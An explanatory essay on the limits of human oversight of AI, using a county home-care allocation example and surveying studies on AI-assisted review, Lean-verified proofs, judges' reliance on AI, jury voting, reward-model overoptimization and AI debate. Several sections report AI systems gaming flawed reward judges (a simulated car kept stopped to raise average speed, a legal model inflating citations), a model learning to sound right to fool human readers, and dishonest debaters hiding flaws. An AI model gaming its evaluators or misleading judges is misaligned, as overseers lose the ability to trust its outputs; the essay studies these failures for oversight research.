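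*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) suggests that pointing people to evidence can also help with long documents. Reviewers checked whether creditors had met the legal requirements to win cases in which the debtor never responded. An AI tool that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24–34%. A caseworker who has to confirm that a file contains a medical assessment, a signature and a current address does much the same job. If a tool saved her as much time, she could review 30–50% more files in the same hours or spend longer on the hard ones.

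*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants could click to reveal the evidence behind an AI's verdict. Those who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more and the evidence less. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that offering evidence beside a verdict may be least helpful to the people who most need to check it.

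### Seventeen million lines

A formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, moves the frontier much further than any of these aids. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI, Claude, is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

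A person reading one line of the proof every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to finish it. The community that maintains Lean certified it in a day. One program checked the 61.6-gigabyte file in three and a quarter minutes and another took 28 minutes, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four things they had to establish. The code had to run without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did. The proof had to be valid, which several independent checkers confirmed. The theorem had to be exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and two tools compared them. Finally, Mathlib's definition had to be right. No program could establish this, but the definition is short enough to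 read, and experts had already examined it.

People therefore had to judge a short statement instead of 17 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, did something similar with an AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100 among 13 million, and he checked those himself for cheating. This was weaker than reading everything, because he had to trust the agent not to miss any, but a person could do it.

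Marro and colleagues' worry that a computer might verify the wrong claim has become a practical problem. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of the results in its October 2026 mathematical papers. In a blog passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard reported that the code for about 38 of those results, or 13%, did not state the paper's main theorem, though he added that OpenAI had never claimed it did. In one case, the paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code proved only a special result from it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a step in OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow where the written argument claims more than the matching Lean code proves. In such cases, a reader can be wrong about what the code has proved even if the code is entirely correct.

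In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard set out tests for AI-written proofs and noted that in many cases nobody had yet done them systematically. The tests are much easier than checking a proof by hand, but somebody has to know they are necessary.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this an appeal to authority because he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Mathematicians do lose that understanding if they stop reading proofs, but someone who uses Lean properly can tell a good proof from a bad one without it.

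### Choices with no theorem to prove

The county could use the same method for part of its work. "The total must not exceed 14,000 hours" and "every bedridden resident gets at least ten hours" are exact rules, so a simple program could quickly check 2,000 allocations against them. If the files were accurate, caseworkers would not need to read them to know that the allocations followed those rules. Somebody would still have to decide whether ten hours was the right minimum.

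The choice between the widow and the man whose daughter cares for him shows what remains. Suppose the last five hours would cut the widow's chance of breaking a hip this year from 10% to 6%, or would let the daughter earn $3,000 more. The county can then calculate the point at which the answer changes:

$3,000 ÷ 0.04 = $75,000

If avoiding a broken hip is worth more than $75,000, the widow should get the hours. Otherwise the man should. An evidence search could improve the estimates of 10% and 6%, a critic could point out that the county had forgotten the daughter's pension, and a program could apply the rule to every resident. None of these can establish whether avoiding a broken hip is worth more than $75,000. The calculation also leaves out anything else that might matter, such as the widow's loneliness or what the daughter would prefer to do.

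This is still progress, because a caseworker who had to weigh two whole lives against each other now has a narrower question, which the county council can debate in public. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly proposes that disagreeing AI systems work together to reduce their dispute to simpler points that a judge can check, instead of trying to persuade the judge. When a choice depends on values, some of those points will be preferences, which the judge cannot check. A narrower question also isn't always easier. Few people know whether $75,000 is a lot for a broken hip, much as Hsee's students did not know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a dictionary.

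Jain and colleagues expect people to keep a role here because human values change and because people are, by definition, more accurate than AI on questions of human preference. That is true of a person's own preferences, but reviewers usually judge on behalf of somebody else. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people identified which of two replies a user had preferred on 46% of the test questions and Sonnet did so on 53%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Being human gives a caseworker no special access to what the widow wants, but the caseworker can ask her.

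One of the researchers' examples shows how help can make this kind of judgement worse. A user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and preferred a reply that ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unaided people chose the same reply, but all three who saw Sonnet's list and all three who worked with Gemini chose the other one. Sonnet had described the question about the film as out of place, and Gemini had marked it as irrelevant with complete confidence. The film had probably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the people nor the models could see. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Home-care files also leave things out, and an AI that treats a gap in the file as a fact about the resident could lead a caseworker to abandon a sound judgement.

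### Practice and disuse

Practice can move the frontier further than a good tool. When Jain and colleagues later retested participants from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of this improvement may have come from weaker participants being less likely to return. In the later round, on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than having no help. A county that tested a tool on new caseworkers might therefore need to test it again a year later.

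Feedback also seems to matter. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more silent defects once they had seen how their code performed. Years of training in philosophy, which offers no such feedback, did not protect people from framing effects. If feedback explains the difference, the county could train caseworkers to notice a missing hospital letter by planting such gaps and revealing them afterwards. Training them to weigh a fall against a lost income would be harder, because the trainer has no answer to reveal.

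The frontier can also move back when people stop practising. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations they did without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. If the AI caused most of it, skilled people can lose a noticeable amount of ability within months.

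Different parts of a skill may fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator after years in which automation had done much of their flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments fairly well. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Oversight depends mostly on this kind of awareness and judgement, so a caseworker might remember how to fill in an assessment long after she had lost the ability to notice when one looked wrong.

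Skill loss can be hard to see while the AI is working. Suppose a county's caseworkers can judge files with up to four conflicts on their own and up to six with the AI's help. After three years of mostly approving its proposals, they can still manage six with help but only three without it. Their everyday results would not change, and the county would discover the loss only when the AI was unavailable or made a mistake that the caseworkers would once have caught.

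The county could have caseworkers set the hours for one file in ten before they see the AI's proposal. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research which found that making people decide first can reduce over-reliance on AI. Deciding first would also keep the caseworkers in practice and let the county check each year how well they can still judge a file on their own.

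## Can a gradual loss of judgement cause an abrupt failure of oversight?

A yearly test of unaided judgement would show the county how fast its caseworkers' ability was declining, but not how its oversight would fail. A slight change in ability can make a caseworker stop checking, or turn a panel's majority from right to wrong. An AI trained on caseworkers' approval can also find the few mistakes they make and repeat them everywhere. These mechanisms change how many bad decisions get through, whereas all-or-nothing scoring only makes a decline look sudden.

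### Deciding whether to check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and accept the result unchecked. She gains when the result is right, loses when it is wrong, and dislikes effort. She knows exactly how reliable the AI is, so the paper's findings don't depend on laziness or misplaced trust.

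If she puts effort s into checking, on a scale from 0 to 1, she catches an AI error with this probability:

φ(s) = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs)

Here α is her skill at checking. The curve is concave, meaning that each extra bit of effort catches less than the bit before. Checking costs her s points, and when she catches an error she redoes the task by hand. If she gives a share d of her files to the AI, her total utility is:

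utility = g + d × f(s)

The term g is what she gets from doing everything by hand, and f(s) is how much better off she is for each file she gives away. In the worked example, a right answer is worth 8 points to her and a wrong one costs her 6. She gets 75% of files right by hand, and the AI gets 65% right. If a file takes C points of effort by hand, then:

f(s) = 0.35 × (10.5 − C) × φ(s) − s − 1.4 + C

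The first term is the value of catching and correcting the AI's errors, which occur in 35% of files. She then subtracts the effort of checking and the 1.4 points she loses because the AI is less accurate than she is, and adds the effort she saves.

Her choice jumps because utility is linear in d. If f(s) is even slightly positive, each file she gives away raises her utility by the same amount, so she gives them all away. If f(s) is slightly negative, she gives away none. The table compares two caseworkers on either side of this boundary. Both are poor at checking (α = 0.1), so even a little checking isn't worth it to them.

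| | Effort by hand: 1.3 points | Effort by hand: 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Utility per file, by hand | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Utility per file, AI unchecked | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Best choice for her | By hand | AI unchecked |
| Files right | 75% | 65% |

The two caseworkers are equally accurate and almost equally quick, but one produces 40% more wrong answers. A small improvement in the AI could also lead the caseworker on the left to stop checking its answers. If its accuracy rose from 65% to 66%, she would get 3.24 points from accepting its answers unchecked, so she would switch, and her share of right answers would drop from 75% to 66%. The employer in the model has more to lose from errors than she does and bears little of the burden of her effort, so her best choice can be bad for the employer.

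Getting better at checking can also lower accuracy. If the same caseworker's α rises from 0.22 to 0.24 while the AI stays at 65%, she switches from working by hand to using the AI and checking it with about half her maximum effort. This saves her work, but she now gets only 70% of files right.

The change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual. For the caseworker on the right, checking becomes worthwhile when α reaches about 0.16, and at 0.17 her optimal effort is still only 0.1. This change also becomes a jump if Huang and colleagues drop their assumption that the first bit of checking is the most productive. That assumption would fail for a file that someone has to read for two minutes before learning anything from it.

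Some of these jumps become more gradual in a more realistic model where tasks vary in difficulty, because a worker may do some files by hand and give others to the AI. But in the example that Huang and colleagues use, the AI's disadvantage and the effort of working by hand both grow in proportion to difficulty, so a caseworker who is too poor at checking to bother still switches on every file at once. They also tried adding a penalty of 0.1 × d² for relying on the AI. The caseworker on the right would then give the AI half of her files, and she would give it all of them only if the effort by hand reached 1.6 points.

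Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking in this way. In maze experiments described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people followed an AI's wrong route less often when coloured highlights made it obvious that the route crossed a barrier. Written turn-by-turn directions did not help, since checking them was as much work as solving the maze. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 200 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions. The benefit disappeared as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones explanations may have increased overreliance.

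Neither result shows a person suddenly giving up checking. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to data on one clinician reading X-rays, but they say this illustrates how to estimate the parameters and does not validate the model. In the 38 cases left after exclusions, the clinician was right on 17 alone and 15 with the AI's help. The experiment also determined when the clinician saw the AI's answer, so it could not have revealed a sudden decision to stop checking.

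If the jump is real, the county couldn't predict it from accuracy, because the first caseworker gets 75% of her files right until the day she switches. The county might be able to predict it by asking her how much effort each file takes and how tempting the AI's answer is. After the switch, a sudden fall in the time she spends per file would be a strong clue that it had happened.

### Majority votes

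An employer worried about individual caseworkers might ask several to vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this helps. Suppose an odd number of people, n, answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them are right is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The majority is right whenever k is more than half of n, so its accuracy is the sum of this expression over all such k. With three people who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right in 16.6% of cases and exactly two in 40.8%, so the majority is right 57.5% of the time.

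Larger panels do better when each person is right more than half the time, because the share of correct votes varies less from case to case. Its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is each person's chance of being right and n is the number of people. That is about five percentage points for 101 people and 1.6 for 1,001. If each person is right 55% of the time, the larger panel gets the wrong answer only when the share of correct votes falls more than three standard deviations below its average. At 45%, the share has to be that far above average for the panel to get the right answer.

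| Each member right | Panel of 1 | Panel of 101 | Panel of 1,001 | Panel of 1,001, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 84% | 99.9% | 69% |
| 52% | 52% | 66% | 90% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48% | 48% | 34% | 10% | 42% |
| 45% | 45% | 16% | 0.1% | 31% |

If members' accuracy falls steadily from 55% to 45%, the panel of 1,001 goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. The larger the panel, the closer this change comes to a sudden drop as members' accuracy crosses 50%.

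In the last column, members' errors are no longer independent. Some files mislead everyone, perhaps because the same hospital letter is missing or the AI has made the same clever argument to each member. Members' accuracy is assumed to vary from file to file, following a bell curve around their average with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A large panel is then right on nearly every file where members are more than 50% accurate, and wrong on nearly all the others. If members average 55%, the panel is right 69% of the time, compared with 99.9% when errors are independent. Its accuracy also changes much less abruptly, rising by about four points when members' average goes from 50% to 51%, compared with about 24 points when errors are independent.

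Real panels probably look more like the last column. Replacing people with AI judges would not solve the problem, since *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that errors can carry over between judges from different model families. People's accuracy can fall below 50%, as it did when Wen and colleagues had readers judge a model that had learned to sound right. But nobody seems to have lowered a large panel's accuracy in small steps to see how its majority verdicts change.

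A narrowing margin in the panel's votes would give some warning. At 55% accuracy, the panel of 1,001 splits about 551 to 450, and at 52% about 521 to 480. The warning disappears once members' accuracy falls well below 50%. At 45%, the panel again splits about 551 to 450, but for the wrong answer. The county could tell the two apart only by including files whose right answer it already knew.

The theorem also applies only when a right answer exists. If caseworkers vote on whether the widow or the man with the daughter should get five hours, the result may flip when support for the widow drops from 51% to 49%. This abrupt change doesn't mean that anyone judged badly.

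### Training against a flawed judge

A judge who rarely makes mistakes can still be a poor guide for training an AI. Suppose a caseworker is right about 999 proposals in 1,000, but gives the other one, which is bad, her highest rating. If the AI submits a single proposal, the chance of a bad one is 0.1%. If it generates 100 and submits the one she would rate highest, the chance is 9.5%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is 99.3%. Her accuracy on a random sample of proposals is 99.9% in every case.

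The standard study of this effect is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the study required, so the researchers used a large AI model as the true standard of quality. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences and used these as judges. In one set of experiments, an AI wrote n answers and the researchers selected the one the judge scored highest, a method called best-of-n. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train the AI to score well with the judge.

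The judge's scores kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the researchers fitted this formula:

true quality = d × (α − βd)

Here d, the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, measures how far selection has shifted the AI's answers from what it would normally write. The coefficient α sets how much selection helps at first, and β sets how quickly the judge's flaws reduce that benefit as d grows. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces d inside the brackets.

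With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, when the judge chooses from about 150 answers. By 22,000 answers, quality has lost a quarter of its gain. This decline is gradual, and Gao and colleagues found that the formula could predict results beyond the data it was fitted to. Fitted to data from up to 1,000 answers, it correctly forecast the results for up to 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the judge. But the researchers warned that their AI was too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, and that a system able to do so might cause sudden changes that break the pattern.

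Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate judge. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that in robot control, choosing from more candidate actions increasingly favours those whose scores are too high.

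This pattern is not universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possibilities as selection gets stronger: true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same bonus to every answer does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The damage comes from errors that favour the kind of answer that selection already favours.

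Improving the judge moves the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only about 41%. They too used an AI model as the true standard, and have not yet tested the rule with human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the judge on fresh human feedback also slows the decline, but helps less each time. Penalising answers that are unfamiliar to the judge is more promising, and largely removed the decline in the experiments reported in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

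The best evidence for a sudden drop comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained AI systems in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game, using nine scoring rules that were each slightly wrong. As the systems grew larger, true performance fell under five of the rules, and four of those drops were sharp.

In one traffic experiment, systems of different sizes controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller systems merged the car, slowing the others slightly. Larger ones kept it stopped on the slip road, because the many cars already on the motorway could then keep moving fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never completed its journey.

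As with the caseworker who stops checking, a small change makes a competing strategy score better, and behaviour switches completely. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends will not catch every such switch. However, their flawed judges were fixed formulas. The systems they compared also differed in size by factors of 100 to 10,000, so some of the drops might look less sudden with more sizes in between.

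*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an example closer to office work, a legal reasoning model trained against an automatic score. Training made the model's answers longer, with more citations and legal jargon, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. The decline started early, with accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions dropping from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps while the score rose.

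There is less evidence from human judges. Wen and colleagues found that people's approval of a model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model's training, although the answers were correct hardly more often. This is the predicted gap between approval and quality, but they measured it only before and after training, so their results can't show whether it opened suddenly. Others later found errors in the training code, which also makes the study a poor guide to how often this happens.

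An organisation that tracked only approval would not know when quality was about to peak or had begun to fall. One with an independent measure of quality could stop near the peak, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that finding the peak is computationally manageable when there is only one. The county could approximate such a measure by having experts spend a day on each of a few dozen files and never using their verdicts for training. This would work for missed strokes and broken rules, but for the choice between the widow and the man with the daughter, it would show only whether the AI was drifting away from those experts' views.

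### Eleven caseworkers who copy one AI

These mechanisms can also reinforce each other. Suppose eleven caseworkers vote on whether a resident qualifies for home care. Each works by hand and is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. Then the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 66%, and all eleven start accepting its answers without checking them, as the caseworker in the earlier example did. Each caseworker's accuracy falls from 75% to 66%, and because all eleven now give the same answer, the majority's accuracy falls from 97% to 66%.

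Individual accuracy has fallen by nine percentage points and the panel's by 31. The votes are now unanimous, which a manager could easily mistake for confidence. If the county used those approvals to train the next version of the AI, that training data would contain no independent human judgement.

So we can't tell from a smooth curve of people's accuracy against difficulty alone whether oversight would fail gradually or abruptly. Real caseworkers differ in how much effort they need to check a file, so they would probably stop checking at different times. The panel would then get worse in stages, and the county could still detect the decline by occasionally comparing votes cast before and after caseworkers saw the AI's answer.

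## Is there a final limit that no time or tool can move?

The failures described so far all have possible remedies, such as giving the county's caseworkers more time, better forms or a critic that points out mistakes. But some philosophers think the structure of the human mind puts certain truths beyond people's reach, whatever help they have. If an AI based a decision on such a truth, no caseworker could ever fully evaluate that decision.

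### Minds closed to some truths

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this condition "cognitive closure". A kind of mind is closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Dogs are closed to the properties of electrons, and McGinn thinks people are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. He takes the same view of free will, the self and meaning. He believes each of these problems has an ordinary scientific answer that people cannot reach.

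*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out three conditions for a claim of cognitive closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. The edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because a cleverer being in the same place couldn't observe anything beyond it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, which rules out problems that people leave unsolved for lack of time, interest or money. Third, it must be complete, so that people could never produce a true theory at all. By this standard, the evidence about hurried, tired or misled reviewers doesn't bear on closure.

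McGinn thinks people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws that combine those elements. He argues that conscious states cannot be explained in this way as products of brain parts. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he also argues from biology that mental abilities use scarce resources, so evolution provides the ones an animal needs and leaves out those that would merely be nice to have. He concludes that closure is a fact of nature and not of logic. Such a limit could be an accident of evolution and still be one that no human can escape.

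Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes a similar view from the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggests that people may be unaware of some crucial concepts in physics, just as a monkey is unaware of Darwinism. He thinks efforts to understand very complex systems, such as our own brains, might reach the limit first.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that humans can explain anything that can be explained. With enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. Deutsch thinks that minds capable of explanation likewise differ only in speed and memory, which people can extend with pencils and computers. On this view, an AI would be another such mind, and humans could in principle understand its reasons.

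One objection is that carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. Suppose the AI performs a trillion multiplications to decide on eleven hours a week for the widow. A caseworker who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would reach the same answer in about 32,000 years, but she might still not know why eleven hours was right. The comparison with computers gives good reason to think that people could carry out any calculation, given unlimited time and paper, but less reason to think that they could understand every explanation.

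In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) make the comparison more cautiously. They suggest that other animals may have fixed limits, as an adding machine does, while people with language, mathematics and other tools may be more like a general-purpose computer. They present this only as a possibility.

### Bafflement is weak evidence

Vlerick and Boudry's main reply to McGinn is that he conflates two kinds of understanding, having a true theory of something and finding a theory intuitive. Neither implies the other. Mathematicians can calculate the number of edges and faces of a four-dimensional cube, although they probably cannot picture one. Physicists can predict particles' behaviour very accurately with quantum mechanics, which even experts find bizarre. Conversely, astronomers once found it easy to grasp the false theory that the sun goes round the earth.

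McGinn writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray" when people think about consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry answer that this confusion shows at most that people would find the true theory hard to grasp, not that they could never discover it. They add that they have refuted McGinn's argument but haven't ruled out closure itself.

The same distinction applies to people who review AI decisions. Nobody intuitively grasps all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but mathematicians have excellent reason to believe the theorem. Similarly, a caseworker might have a reliable test for a good allocation without understanding why it is good. She might also find a false explanation completely satisfying, as many of Wen and colleagues' readers did.

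Boudry and colleagues also object that McGinn and those who agree with him consider a single brain without tools. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have built instruments that detect it. No scientist can keep track of the whole climate system, but scientists can model it on computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, although physicists collectively do. Boudry and colleagues argue that because people can keep inventing and combining tools, anyone who calls a problem unsolvable must show that no possible combination would help.

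To illustrate the danger of predicting limits, they imagine alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens find a species that evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, and conclude that it will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since, yet physicists now understand curved space-time well.

This is a fair warning, but it is based only on a question that people went on to answer. We have no list of the questions that nobody has asked, so we can't use past success to estimate how many of them are beyond us. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, accepts that some of these questions may stay out of reach for ever, but holds that we can say nothing about them. That is a good reply to McGinn, who claims that people will never solve particular problems, but a weaker one to someone who claims only that unsolvable problems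 exist.

### A wall or a swamp

Boudry and colleagues think that inquiry is more likely to slow down gradually than to stop all at once, which is how people often imagine a cognitive limit. Each advance would take more effort than the last, and no particular point would mark the end. They quote the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that every advance in science makes the next one harder.

If they are right, people's understanding would fail by degrees, but there could still be a final limit. Suppose each decade of research explains half as much as the decade before. Progress would never stop, yet the total would never exceed twice what the first decade achieved. So the argument against a wall doesn't show that people could eventually understand everything. It also concerns the pace of research, and a caseworker who has to decide by Friday may face a much more definite limit.

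The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects to the comparison with animals. A dog cannot find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it cannot understand the question either. People do understand the questions that McGinn thinks they cannot answer, and they can improve a question by discussing it. Boudry doubts that there are questions people can fully understand but never answer.

Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, defends McGinn by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. He argues that Dennett's objection, which Uriah Kriegel has also raised, does not affect the analogy with animals' non-linguistic closure. If this defence works, the comparison with animals still supports the possibility of human closure, but it doesn't show that any particular problem is closed to humans.

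### Can a large enough team follow any reasoning?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a person who has an hour to answer a hard question and can pass parts of it to assistants. Each assistant also has an hour and can pass on smaller parts, and so on. Christiano asks whether a large enough team of this kind could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally cannot understand it.

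He tried to make the question precise with a property he calls "ascription universality". Roughly, a team has it if the team knows everything that any sufficiently simple computation could know. To compare a team with the county's AI, we would first ask the team for its beliefs and take the answers at face value. We would then consider every reasonable way of working out what the AI believes, including from its behaviour and internal workings, because it might not report everything it knows. The team "dominates" the AI if an observer who learned both estimates of some quantity X would always side with the team:

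observer's best guess of X, given team's estimate x and AI's estimate y ≈ x

Suppose the team estimates the widow's risk of a broken hip at 10% and the AI estimates it at 6%. If the team dominates the AI, an observer who heard both figures would still say about 10%, because the team's estimate would already reflect any useful information behind the AI's. If the AI's figure would move the observer to 8%, it may reflect something the team missed.

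Universality requires this for every question and every computation up to some level of complexity, with a team only slightly more powerful than the computation. The complexity has to be limited because no fixed team could dominate computations of unlimited complexity. Universality also depends on the observer. If a county official knows something the team doesn't, the official has a reason to disagree with the team, so the team would not be universal to that official.

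Christiano worried most about methods that work for reasons nobody knows. Suppose a computer searches millions of formulas and finds one that predicts falls from small irregularities in residents' phone calls and has been right about thousands of past cases. The team cannot ignore that record, which is good evidence, but would also have to work out everything the formula implies about residents' health. Christiano was more hopeful about reasoning that somebody had designed and could justify. He offered a preliminary definition and did not prove that any team of people satisfies it.

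In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think AI is likely to surpass people less by raw computing power than by learning facts about the world that people have not learned. If so, the AI's best evidence might be a pattern in a huge amount of data, which would be hard to break into steps that people could check.

### What a judge with little time can verify

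Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 partly because of a result in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They compared a human judge to a computer that runs in "polynomial time", meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Such a judge can check solutions to many puzzles that it could not solve itself. If two debaters with unlimited computing power argue before it, the judge can decide any problem in a much larger class, called PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

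The judge can do this because it needs to follow only one line of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate it has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a long calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads where the alleged error is and then checks that step against the two results it depends on. For a calculation with s steps, the number of bits (yes-or-no digits) that the judge must read is at most:

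log₂(s) + 3

A calculation with about a million steps requires 23 bits, and one with about a billion requires 33. On this measure, very long reasoning takes hardly more work to judge than short reasoning.

PSPACE has a definite boundary, but it separates classes of problems rather than marking a level of difficulty at which a person's judgement fails. The limit also depends on the rules of the debate, and debates with other rules can reach harder problems. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge always checks her step correctly. It also assumes that the right answer is exactly defined, which isn't true of the choice between the widow and the man with the daughter.

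### A flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest one may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes's debaters ran into with physics questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers.

A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. If the honest debater challenges a range, she divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the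 same claim about each. If he guesses at random, his chance of picking the range that contains the factor in all six of the first six rounds is one in a million.

A judge would see a long argument in which every step she checks looks correct, and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere. She would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the opponent dishonest.

One way around the problem is to require a complete written argument that a person could check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an earlier protocol of this kind, in which neither debater needs unlimited computing power and the judge makes few checks. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument, so the protocol loses much of debate's appeal for very long reasoning.

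In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, still divides her argument into smaller claims, but the estimator, Bob, no longer has to find the false one. He only gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She earns more the further Bob's estimate is from the truth.

Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that claim the same way, his error in the next round will be about one point. So she gains very little by hiding a flaw she cannot find herself.

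Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, hold his own against a dishonest Alice with computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is "stable". An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts produce only a small doubt about the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a conclusion depends on 100 separate claims all being true, its ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each claim could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

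For safety, the protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones. A single wrong step can invalidate a long mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the proof checker Lean for mathematical claims and debate for the rest. Some honest arguments would still be too fragile for this kind of debate and too informal for Lean. If a correct allocation could be explained only through a chain of 100 uncertain steps about a resident's life, the AI could have the right answer and still lose the debate.

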